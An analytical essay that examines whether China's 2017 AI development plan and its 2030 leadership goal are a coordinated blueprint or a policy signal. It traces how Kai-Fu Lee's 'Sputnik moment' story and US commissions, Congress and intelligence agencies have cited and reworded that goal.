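# How US national security voices read China's 2030 AI leadership goal as a blueprint

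## What China's 2017 plan says about 2030

China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. The plan covers research, industry, public services, defence and regulation, and sets targets for artificial intelligence (AI) for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2030 goal is to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center". US commissions, members of Congress, intelligence agencies and popular authors have since cited that goal as evidence that China is running a coordinated effort to overtake the United States.

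How much we can infer from the 2030 goal depends on whether it describes an organised programme or declares an ambition. On the *blueprint reading*, the goal is a coordinated, funded programme that the Chinese state is carrying out in order to overtake the United States. On the *signal reading*, Beijing is using the goal to show officials and companies what it favours, without settling how, or whether, they will reach it. The two readings overlap, since a signal from Beijing can direct a lot of money and a real programme can be vague. But the blueprint reading involves separate claims about coordination, funding and purpose, and a passage in the plan can support one of these without supporting the others.

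### The document

Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, describes the 2017 plan as China's first dedicated AI strategy. "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan from 2015, covered smart and internet technologies but did not explicitly mention AI. The State Council issued the 2017 plan as State Council Document No. 35, with a covering notice to every provincial government and ministry. The best-known English translation omits the notice, but the Foundation for Law and International Affairs included it in its version of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The notice's operative words are "please carefully implement", so the plan is formally an instruction to lower levels of government, although the notice includes no deadline or penalty.

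The best-known translation is *Full Translation*, by four China specialists (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017). Its introduction describes the plan in a single sentence as both an "aspirational document" and a "top-level design blueprint". The word "blueprint" has a basis in the plan's closing chapter, where the State Council urges officials to "carry out the blueprint to the end", a stock political slogan about sticking to a plan once the leadership has adopted it.

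### Three steps to 2030

The targets move from catching up, to leading in places, to leading overall.

| By | Level of technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
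| 2030 | theories, technologies and applications at "world-leading levels" | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

Each step also has targets for rules and institutions. The State Council wanted the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, initial AI laws and a capacity to assess AI safety by 2025, and a more comprehensive legal system by 2030.

In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, the sentence about 2030 begins "by 2030, China's AI theories, technologies, and applications should achieve world-leading levels". The famous clause, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center", comes next. The rest, which people quote much less often, is about "visible results" in an intelligent economy and society, and an "important foundation" for China to become a leading innovative nation and an economic power.

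"Primary" is a translator's choice. The Chinese original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), uses the phrase 世界主要人工智能创新中心, in which 主要 can mean "main", "major" or "principal". Chinese has no articles, so the phrase could mean either *the* main centre or *a* main centre, and any argument that depends on "the" depends on the English translation. Translations from 2017 differ. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs chose "the major" centre, while McDonald's Associated Press report, *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* (2017), has "a principal world center", which would leave room for others. Creemers and colleagues also dropped a small qualifier from their 2030 sentence, 总体 ("on the whole"), which comes before "reach world-leading levels" in the original. Still, reaching world-leading levels in theory, technology and application is a very large ambition under any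 translation.

The plan's money figures are targets for the size of the industry (产业规模, "industry scale"), meaning how much business the sector should do, not sums that the state undertook to spend. The plan contains no overall budget, and McDonald noted at the time that it gave "no details of financial commitments or legal changes". Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations a month after the release, Laskai put China's AI industry at around 10 billion RMB, or 1.5 billion dollars, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*. If that count is on the same basis as the plan's core figure, the State Council wanted the core industry to grow fifteenfold by 2020 and a hundredfold by 2030.

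The Chinese state's own spending on AI is harder to establish, because its published accounts rarely single out AI. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, made a rough estimate for 2018 of between 13.5 and 57.5 billion RMB, or about 2 to 8.4 billion dollars. They started with the finance ministry's totals for research and development, used grant records and funding calls to work out what share of civilian projects concerned AI, and applied a similar share to a guess at military research spending. They had little confidence in the exact numbers but more in the conclusion that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. Their estimate excludes state-backed venture funds, which they thought might have put a few billion dollars more into AI businesses. Reading the 1 trillion RMB target as a government budget therefore confuses the hoped-for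 size of a market with public spending.

By the official count, China has already passed the plan's 2030 target for the core AI industry. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the sector at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the plan's target for that year. Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026) reports that a day later the head of the state planning agency, Zheng Shanjie, forecast that related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by the end of 2030, the same figure the State Council chose in 2017. The plan does not define which firms belong to the "core", so it is hard to know how comparable the 2025 count is with its targets. Even a perfect count would not show whether China had achieved the larger goal of AI leadership, because a country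 could have an enormous AI market and still come second in research.

### Competition without a named rival

In the plan, the State Council never mentions the United States or any other country that China is to displace. It compares China with "developed countries" as a group. Elsa Kania, one of the four translators, wrote in *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, published in The Diplomat, that China sought to advance in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". The reference to surpassing the United States was Kania's own inference.

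The inference was understandable, since a country that intends to lead must overtake whichever country is ahead, and the plan describes AI in competitive terms. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says the major developed countries are already trying to seize the initiative. It says China must treat AI as a matter of national strategy and take the initiative itself. The first paragraph lists building a "first-mover advantage" as one of the plan's purposes. The 2030 step includes "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology", a military metaphor for the positions from which one side can dominate the field.

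Still, passing the leader may be the purpose of a policy or only a consequence of its success, and it is unclear from the text which is meant. Alongside its language about rivals, the plan also contains a good deal about working with foreigners. The State Council encourages foreign AI companies to open research centres in China, wants Chinese firms to cooperate with leading universities abroad, and proposes joint international standards. A sceptic can answer that these are ways of acquiring know-how, and the plan does include making use of "international innovation resources". The 2030 step that contains the phrase "commanding heights" also includes the milder aim that China have an "important impact" on international AI research.

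### What supports the blueprint reading

The strongest support for coordination comes from a principle headed "Systems Layout", in which the State Council tells officials to use the advantages of the socialist system to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". The phrase is associated with large state projects, in which the central government picks an objective and directs people and money towards it. The Chinese text repeats the phrase in the passage on running the main AI research projects, but English readers can easily miss it because Creemers and colleagues translated it there as "focus on doing things".

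The plan also includes arrangements for carrying it out, which suggests it was more than a statement of ambition. The State Council put a committee on science and technology reform in charge of overall coordination and created an AI Plan Implementation Office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology. It asked for annual and phased implementation plans, a named unit responsible for each task, and yearly and mid-term evaluations. It also set out a "1 + N" group of projects, in which the "1" is a new national AI research project on basic theory and widely shared technologies, and the "N" is the AI work in other national programmes, including existing ones for chips and high-performance computing.

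Defence appears throughout the plan. Its guiding ideology includes the "deep integration of AI with the economy, society and national defense", and the 2025 and 2030 steps both list defence among the fields where AI should spread. One of the six groups of tasks covers military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies, which the translators also call "civil-military integration". Under this heading, the State Council wants AI to support command and decision-making, defence equipment and "military deduction" (war-gaming). It encourages civilian researchers to take on major defence projects, and wants AI technologies of all kinds "quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation". It also wants defence technology to find civilian uses, but for a defence planner in Washington, the explicit aim of moving civilian technology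 into the military matters more.

These passages establish that the State Council wanted coordination and military benefits. They are much weaker evidence about funding, and evidence that the plan aimed to overtake the United States in particular has to come from outside the text.

### What supports the signal reading

The principle directly after "Systems Layout" is "Market-Dominant", in the translators' wording. It gives companies the main role in choosing technical approaches and setting product standards, and leaves planning, policy support, regulation and ethics to government. The chapter on resources starts from "existing finances" and similarly describes a system of financial support "guided by the financial administration and dominated by the market". Public money is to go to basic research, shared technologies and demonstration projects, while venture capital, stock markets and industry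 funds are to bring in private investors. Even the sentence with the second appeal to concentrate forces goes on to call for full use of market mechanisms.

Much of the plan also concerns domestic problems. It presents AI as a new engine for an economy undergoing a difficult restructuring, and as help with an ageing population and environmental limits. It calls for AI in hospitals, schools, courts, care homes and fisheries. Some of this agenda is about control. The plan describes AI as able to detect shifts in public mood early and as irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. But a government can want all of this without considering its rank against the United States, which weakens the blueprint reading's claim about the plan's purpose.

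The State Council also acknowledged China's weaknesses in 2017. It claimed a world lead in speech and image recognition and second place in papers and patents, but admitted to "lacking major original results" in basic theory and core algorithms, and to gaps in high-end chips, equipment, materials and software. The supply of top talent was "far from meeting demand". These admissions fit an ambition that the government could not yet be sure of reaching, but they fit a serious programme equally well, since planning to close the gaps would require identifying them.

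The plan is least detailed about how its tasks would achieve its goal. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) counted 530 English words in the part on strategic objectives and 6,704 in the part on tasks, which range from swarm intelligence to parcel sorting. The tasks part describes what the government would like to exist but seldom gives a sum of money, a date or the name of the body responsible, and Laskai found "few concrete actionable steps" in it. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), a commentary by the plan's translators, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, acknowledged the vagueness but insisted that the plan contained "real signals and measures".

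The industry ministry later supplied some of the missing detail in a three-year action plan for the period to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) presents it as one of several documents that flesh out the State Council's more general plan, in this case with some concrete metrics. The State Council left the specifics for the decade after 2020 open and told officials to adjust plans and projects as the technology changed.

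## Kai-Fu Lee and the "Sputnik moment" story

The best-known explanation for China's 2017 AI plan is that the country had a "Sputnik moment" when the computer program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor based in Beijing, popularised this account in *AI Superpowers* (2018). A "Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite of 1957, is a rival's technical feat that shocks a country into mobilising. American writers soon reversed the comparison, describing China's plan as the shock and the United States as the country that had to mobilise.

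### Lee and his argument

Lee moved to Tennessee as a teenager and wrote a doctoral thesis on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University. He worked for Apple, set up Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 and ran Google's Chinese business from 2005 to 2009. He then founded the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. At a 2018 Council on Foreign Relations event, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he said that the firm invested almost entirely in China and that AI was its biggest area. Brent Crane's 2025 profile of Lee in The Wire China puts the firm's assets at $3 billion and lists Chinese government bodies among its backers, including the finance bureau of the city of Xiamen, which invested roughly $68 million. Lee therefore had a financial interest in his prediction that Chinese AI companies would win, though he knew those companies better than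 most American commentators did and may have been right.

Lee's argument depends on his view that, as of 2018, AI had produced only one real breakthrough, deep learning, in which a program learns a narrow task from huge amounts of data. If no second breakthrough was coming soon, inventing new methods would matter less than applying the existing one. Lee conceded that the United States had ten times as many "super experts", but he thought China had more of the ordinary engineers who turn known methods into products. He also thought China's entrepreneurs were tougher because they had survived fiercer competition at home.

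His most important point was that China had more data. Lee estimated that a Chinese app had three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and collected three to four times as much data on each of them, since people in China paid for meals, bicycle rides and even taxes by phone. He multiplied the two to get a tenfold advantage, which is a rough guess. In the book he called data "the new oil" and China "the new Saudi Arabia". The government also helped, mostly through local subsidies and infrastructure such as roads built for driverless cars.

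Lee acknowledged to the Council on Foreign Relations audience that his premise "may very well be wrong" and that a new breakthrough would probably favour the United States.

### From the Go matches to the plan

Lee's story begins in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought in 2014, built the program. More than 280 million people in China watched the match, and by Kai-Fu Lee's account the country caught an "artificial intelligence fever" overnight. In May 2017 AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, a 19-year-old from China who was then the world's top player. Less than two months later the State Council issued its plan. Venture capitalists "responded to that call", Lee wrote, and China's share of the world's AI venture funding reached 48% in 2017, passing the US share for the first time.

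Lee did not invent the comparison. The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* (2017) called AlphaGo a second Sputnik a year before his book appeared. It cited two professors who had helped shape the plan and told the New York Times that the Go matches had galvanised China's politicians. Their testimony is the best evidence for the story, because they had seen some of the policymaking themselves.

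The dates fit the first match, against Lee Sedol, better than the second, against Ke Jie. The last Ke Jie game was on 27 May 2017, and the State Council completed the plan on 8 July. Six weeks is very little time to write a plan that runs to 2030 and covers subjects from military command to fisheries, and the work had begun earlier. Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?* (2017), a discussion page with comments from 29 May, quotes a New York Times report that China was already "readying a new multibillion-dollar initiative". The newspaper's sources were two professors who had by then advised the government on it. Ke Jie's defeat may have added urgency, but it almost certainly did not start the drafting. It is unclear when the drafting began, but the Lee Sedol match, sixteen months before the plan, was early enough to have prompted it.

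Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) noted that Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat. The ban suggests officials feared a humiliation, but it makes a nationwide shock in May 2017 less plausible.

American policy is another possible trigger. In October 2016 the Obama White House published reports on the future of AI and on federal AI research, which Chinese officials probably read closely. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2019, the analyst Gregory Allen described Chinese officials as having "substantive and timely knowledge" of AI developments in the United States. The plan's remark that the major developed countries were already trying to seize the initiative also fits this explanation, but neither piece of evidence proves that the reports prompted the plan.

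One of those reports also complicates the idea that Go prompted China's interest in AI. According to Wired's *It's too Late to Stop China From Becoming an AI Superpower* (2017), the White House found that China had overtaken the United States in the number of deep learning papers as early as 2013. Chinese researchers were therefore already working on deep learning well before AlphaGo's famous matches.

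The last step in Lee's story, from the plan to the investment, has a similar problem. The 48% figure covers all of 2017, and more than half of that year had passed before the State Council released the plan. Some of the investment that Lee presented as a response to the plan must have come before it.

Later writers disagree about which match was the shock. Allen chose the Lee Sedol match in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017). So did the political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020). They cited Kai-Fu Lee's book and added that everything began with "President Xi Jinping's personal reaction" to the defeat. In the chapter excerpted by the Asia Society, Kai-Fu Lee wrote of investors, entrepreneurs and officials but did not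 mention Xi. Allison and Schmidt also mixed up the players, writing that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2017.

Arthur Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2024, chose the Ke Jie match as the turning point, writing, "On May 25, 2017, the world changed." Several of his sentences match Lee's almost word for word, but Herman made the story about a government that "mobilized the nation to dominate this new technology". He added that Xi had set aside $150 billion in government funding for AI. That is close to the dollar value of the plan's 1 trillion RMB industry target, which Herman may have mistaken for a budget. Allen gave the same figure for China's 2014 semiconductor plan. Either way, it is far above Acharya and Arnold's estimate of China's public spending on AI research.

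### What Lee said about the plan

Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese policies of this kind are best understood as "setting the tone, not as a huge funding source of a trillion dollars". As far as he knew, the State Council had attached no money to the AI plan. The plan made banks and other customers more willing to buy AI software, and the companies in his portfolio "sold a lot more after the plan came out, but it wasn't government money". Local governments then chose their own projects and paid for them. For instance, Nanjing budgeted for research parks near its universities, and Zhejiang province built a highway with sensors that communicate with cars.

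The blueprint reading relies on Lee's story, but Lee himself favoured the signal reading, and he thought the signal was powerful. *Why China will win the global race for complete AI dominance* (2018), an article on Sinovation Ventures' website, quotes him as saying that State Council papers "have teeth in terms of very strong local execution". His example was an earlier campaign for entrepreneurship, which evidently changed behaviour across the country while wasting a good deal of money. He said it had led to 66,000 business incubators in two years. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that most of the start-up accelerators had not been very successful, but that the campaign had made young people and their families much less afraid of start-ups.

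The same article opens with the much stronger claim that China will be the dominant player in AI by 2030, and that this is "government policy from Beijing" rather than a forecast. A journalist wrote those words, though readers could easily mistake them for Lee's because the article is on his firm's website. AI Superpowers' *In the Media*, the press page for Lee's book, lists the article as a Wired UK piece from 16 April 2018, and Lee appears in it only as an interviewee.

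Lee also rejected the idea that AI was a contest one country must lose. In a 2018 interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, he said that American and Chinese companies mostly served different markets, and that people should not "continue to represent this as a war". As an investor with interests in both countries, he had good reason to say so. American writers who borrowed his Sputnik comparison generally left this out.

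### A Sputnik for America

The reversal began before Lee's book appeared. In November 2017 Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, summarised the plan for a Washington audience. According to CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said that China planned to catch up by 2020, to be "better than us" by 2025 and to dominate the AI industries by 2030. The plan's 2025 target is more modest, with only some technologies and applications leading the world. Schmidt then recalled that Sputnik had led to NASA's creation and told the audience, "This is that moment."

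Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was there. In Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (2017), he said Schmidt's remarks made him think of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev saying "We will bury you". The comparison suits China's plan better than Sputnik does, because Khrushchev was threatening something he had not yet done.

The Sputnik version persisted, however. By the end of the month, Cohen's CNN article *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (2017) had reported Work's view that the United States faced another "Sputnik moment". A year later, Ignatius's *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S* (2018) presented this as the shared view of corporate and government leaders. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018 and Schmidt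 chaired, combined the two versions in its final report of March 2021, which said that the Go victory had "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States.

The reversed analogy is flawed because Sputnik was an achievement, which Americans could see in the night sky and hear by radio. The 2030 goal was a declaration about something thirteen years away, made in a plan in which China admitted to serious weaknesses in its research, chips and talent. Allen wanted the United States to act, but he explained the difference well. He argued that Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed both that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it. China learned both lessons about AI from AlphaGo, but Americans could learn only the first from China's plan because, as Allen agreed, China was still behind.

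Work answered that waiting for a real Sputnik would be a mistake: "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind." There is some historical support for his position. Schmidt remarked that "everybody knew" the Soviet launch was coming, and Lehman observes in *Sputnik Like Events* that few technological surprises are totally unexpected. On this view, the lesson of 1957 is to take a rival's stated intentions seriously before it carries them out.

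China's declared goal can justify an inexpensive response more easily than a costly one. Schmidt asked for more basic research funding and for visas for foreign scientists, both of which would have helped the United States even if China missed every target. But a declaration is not evidence of Chinese capability, so on its own it cannot justify a costly measure that makes sense only if China is about to take the lead.

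In January 2025, people making the Sputnik comparison finally had a Chinese achievement to point to. Manning (2025), in *China's AI Surge*, had already announced a "New Sputnik Moment" on 14 January, citing Chinese investment and military-civil fusion. Within days the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, and the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". R1 fits the comparison much better than the plan did, because anyone could download and test it. It is weaker evidence for reading the plan as a blueprint, since DeepSeek was a private company that grew out of a hedge fund. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) nevertheless listed "the DeepSeek surprise" among the breakthroughs showing that the United States might lose to China.

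Americans who tell the story can also have a commercial interest in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement addressed to President Trump in January 2025, with the message "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement came from Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the US military.

### Lee's forecast so far

Accounts of Lee's prediction in the autumn of 2018 gave different timelines. The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018) reported that China would take the lead in five years. Pressman and Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, gave the timeline as "within a decade". According to NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, Lee said in a talk there that China's business AI could pull ahead in as few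 as two years.

The five-year deadline passed in 2023 with American companies clearly ahead. Lee's caveat explains much of why the prediction failed. Generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, was the kind of advance he had said would favour the United States, and the huge amounts of payment and shopping data he had counted on gave Chinese companies no comparable lead in it. In 2023 he founded 01.AI to build language models in China because, he said, Chinese businesses would otherwise "fall way behind". Early in 2025 the business professor Arun Sundararajan told The Wire China that the prediction of Chinese leadership "certainly seems to have been premature".

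*China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (Frey 2020) warned against such forecasts by recalling that many Americans in the 1980s expected Japan to overtake them in computing. But China has since come much closer to overtaking the United States than that comparison suggests. The computer scientist Greg Slabaugh argues that it already dominates research in some fields, including computer vision. The case for Chinese success has also moved back towards Lee's 2018 argument about application. The Daily Caller article maintains that Beijing is competing to spread AI cheaply and widely, not to build the best technology.

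The ten-year version of his forecast runs until 2028. The best American models are still ahead of the best Chinese ones. Lee also still makes his caveat about breakthroughs. He says in *The Race for Global Domination in AI* that if an American company reached human-level AI by methods nobody else knew, "they may really squash the rest of the world".

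## How US commissions, Congress and intelligence agencies use the goal

American officials usually cite the 2030 goal to argue for action. They say that China has declared it will lead the world in AI, has backed the declaration with a coordinated plan and public money, and aims to overtake the United States, so Washington must mobilise too. The declaration appears in the 2017 plan, but the claims about money and purpose need other evidence, and officials differ a good deal in how much they offer.

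### The NSCAI's case for mobilising

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence came closest to making the whole argument. Its 15 members were technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals. The commission's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) described China as "organized, resourced, and determined to win the technology competition". It added that since 2017 China had set AI goals and timelines, "with resources backed by committed leadership", to lead the world by 2030.

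The commissioners cited only the English translation of the 2017 plan for that last claim. The translation is good evidence for the goals and timelines, but the plan has no overall budget, so it cannot show that the resources existed. The commissioners held their own government to a stricter standard, which should also apply to Beijing's documents. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter summary from the final report, they complained that Washington "champions AI leadership in speeches and memorandums" while deploying few resources.

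The draft's other evidence is mixed. The commissioners quoted Gregory Allen's 2019 study for CNAS, among other sources, to show that the Chinese state and leading companies work together. Allen argued that SenseTime and other "AI Champions" held their dominant positions in exchange for cooperating extensively with China's national security community. The commissioners cited a 2020 essay that their own chairman, Eric Schmidt, wrote with Graham Allison to support the claim that China was already an AI peer in some areas. They gave no source for one of their most serious charges, that China was executing a "centrally-directed systematic plan" to extract AI knowledge from abroad through espionage, recruitment, technology transfer and investment.

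In the opening letter of NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, Schmidt and his vice-chairman, Robert Work, wrote that they "take seriously China's ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within ten years. The 2017 plan does not state this ambition, since it names no rival. They cited no source for it, though few readers would expect footnotes in a letter.

The chapter summary is more measured. The commissioners judged that the United States generally ranked ahead in the leading indexes, that the gap was closing quickly, and that China stood "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade. That forecast could be right whatever Beijing intends. They also described China as guided by "a constellation of AI plans" for ministries, universities and companies. A constellation is looser than a blueprint, because many plans can share the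 same aims without anyone managing them as one programme.

The commissioners asked for $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chipmaking, and they expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years. They proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president, to write a national technology strategy, and a Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government. But they said they were not calling for "a state-directed economy, a five-year plan" or an American version of military-civil fusion. They also wanted regular talks with China on science and technology, and warned that sharply cutting research and business ties could hurt Americans.

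Much of this would make sense without the 2030 goal, which mainly gave the commissioners a reason to hurry. The case for chip subsidies, for instance, rested on the fact that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips, and that plant would be just as exposed if China had no AI plan.

### Allen's evidence from inside China

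Allen had better evidence about Chinese intentions than the plan alone. In the second half of 2018 he made four trips to China and met senior diplomats, the heads of military AI research organisations, and company executives. He concluded that the 2017 plan and "Made in China 2025" formed the core of China's AI strategy, and that the top leadership paid sustained attention to both.

His main evidence was a study session that Xi Jinping led in October 2018 for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Xi said that China must march "in the front ranks" of AI theory and occupy "the high ground" in core technologies. He also wanted those technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". The speech makes it hard to dismiss the 2030 goal as a forgotten slogan. Still, several countries can be in the front ranks at once, and a country could achieve technological independence while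 remaining second.

Allen acknowledged that China did not publish its total spending on AI, but he thought national and local governments were "clearly" spending tens of billions of dollars. At least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, or about $14.7 billion. Acharya and Arnold's estimate for 2018 was far lower, but the two estimates do not necessarily conflict. Theirs covered a single year of research spending, while Allen included large local pledges, some of which may have covered several years or never been spent. Allen's figure is therefore reasonable evidence that officials responded to the plan on a large scale, but weak evidence of a centrally funded programme.

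Allen's strongest evidence about China's purpose is military. He found that the Chinese government saw AI as a chance to "leapfrog" the United States, meaning to skip a generation of weapons in which it was behind and adopt the next one sooner. A scholar at a Chinese think tank told him that the Americans would probably spend too much on maintaining mature systems and too little on disruptive new ones. Allen's example was China's investment in cheap unmanned submarines that could threaten American aircraft carriers. The United States is the named opponent here, but threatening carriers cheaply is a narrower aim than leading the world in AI, and China's military would presumably pursue it even if no civilian plan had set a 2030 date.

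Allen also reported much that was less useful to the commissioners. Chinese diplomats and military scholars told him they feared an AI arms race, and he did not assume they were insincere, since governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. He also warned that "prevailing views in American commentary on China's AI efforts" differed greatly from what he had come to believe were the facts.

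### Congress and its China commission

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of USCC's 2024 report, recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains. Under this proposal, the government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating so that the project gets national priority.

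The commissioners made a serious case that Chinese technology plans can work. They noted that a national project produced China's atomic bomb in 1964, and that later state programmes supported a supercomputer that was once the world's fastest. "Made in China 2025" set market-share targets for domestic products, and the commissioners cited an April 2024 South China Morning Post report that China had met or exceeded 86% of the plan's targets. They also acknowledged that state support had produced mixed results and the usual inefficiencies of central planning.

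They wrote that China "hopes to eclipse the United States across the full spectrum of national power", but also that it wants to stop depending on technologies that foreigners could cut off and to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan. These last two aims are compatible with wanting to lead, but a country that only wanted to be harder to coerce would also have good reason to pursue them.

The weak point is the assumption that China is racing to build AGI. The Manhattan Project began amid fears that Germany was working on a bomb, but none of the USCC's key findings describes a Chinese project to build AGI. The findings put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and describe China as "having mixed success" across the main areas of AI competition. They also don't mention the 2030 goal, only a general ambition to become a world leader in science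 and technology. That ambition can justify close attention and more research funding, but a crash programme for AGI needs evidence that China is attempting one too, because otherwise the American programme could give Beijing a reason to start.

By 2026 the USCC had a different account of how China might come to lead. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff research paper, argues that cheap open models, which anyone can download and adapt, let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots use AI widely, and that this use generates real-world data for improving the next models. The paper links this to the "interlocking innovation flywheels" of the commission's 2025 annual report, the idea that progress in one Chinese industry speeds up progress in related ones. American companies might find the resulting advantages hard to copy, even if their models kept scoring higher on tests.

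This mechanism is plausible and much more specific than a declaration about 2030. It also makes the forecast of Chinese leadership harder to disprove, because on this account the United States could have the best models in 2030 and still be losing.

The latest official work describes an even broader aim. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights". The stack is all the layers of technology from chips to finished models. The House Select Committee on China had used similar language in April, writing in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications". The committee presented this as a search for autonomy that would strengthen China's military. Autonomy worries American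 planners, particularly if it makes export controls useless, but it is a different aim from leading the world in AI.

Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, did use the date when he testified before the same committee that day. His testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), called China a "fast-following adversary" with "grand ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030". He accepted that China's purpose was hostile, but immediately added that its ambitions exceeded its abilities.

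On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House China and homeland security committees released a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in American products. The House Select Committee on China announced it in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Over seven months, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. They concluded that China distributes open models as a strategy to make other countries dependent on it.

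The chairmen had more direct evidence for this argument than the 2030 goal, so they did not need to rely on it. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and they point to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power that help loss-making developers stay in business. This evidence supports the claims about coordination and money considerably better than the 2017 plan, which the NSCAI cited.

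The strategy less clearly explains the spread of the models. The committees themselves found that American companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open alternative at the price customers want. Chinese developers could be releasing open models for the same commercial reasons as companies elsewhere. The committees also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, China has been closing the gap partly by relying on the country it supposedly means to replace, which supports the charge of theft more than the prediction that China will lead.

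### What the intelligence agencies add

The US intelligence agencies make the boldest public claim about China's purpose, but they state it briefly. Their 2024 Annual Threat Assessment described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and focused on surveillance, fake content and new weapons. By 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies were describing a Chinese national strategy to displace the United States by 2030. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) repeated the aim and date in its March 2026 assessment.

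The wording has changed considerably since the State Council wrote its sentence about 2030.

| Document | Wording | What it adds to the plan's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| State Council, 2017, in translation | "making China the world's primary AI innovation center" | |
| NSCAI, draft, January 2021 | "to lead the world in AI by 2030" | "Lead the world" replaces "innovation center"; the same sentence adds "resources" |
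| NSCAI, final report, March 2021 | "to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade" | The United States as the country to pass |
| 2025 assessment, quoted by Defense One | "most influential AI power by 2030", the position China would take from the United States through a "multifaceted, national-level strategy" | A strategy aimed at displacement; influence as the measure of success |
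| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" | Displacement as the aim, with no strategy mentioned in the sentence |

Some of these changes are fair paraphrase, since a country that comes first has necessarily passed the United States. But "displace" makes passing the United States the goal rather than a consequence. It also suggests that China can succeed only if the United States loses, whereas an "innovation center" could succeed alongside others. The 2025 phrase "most influential AI power" differs most from the plan, which is mostly about research, industry and public services.

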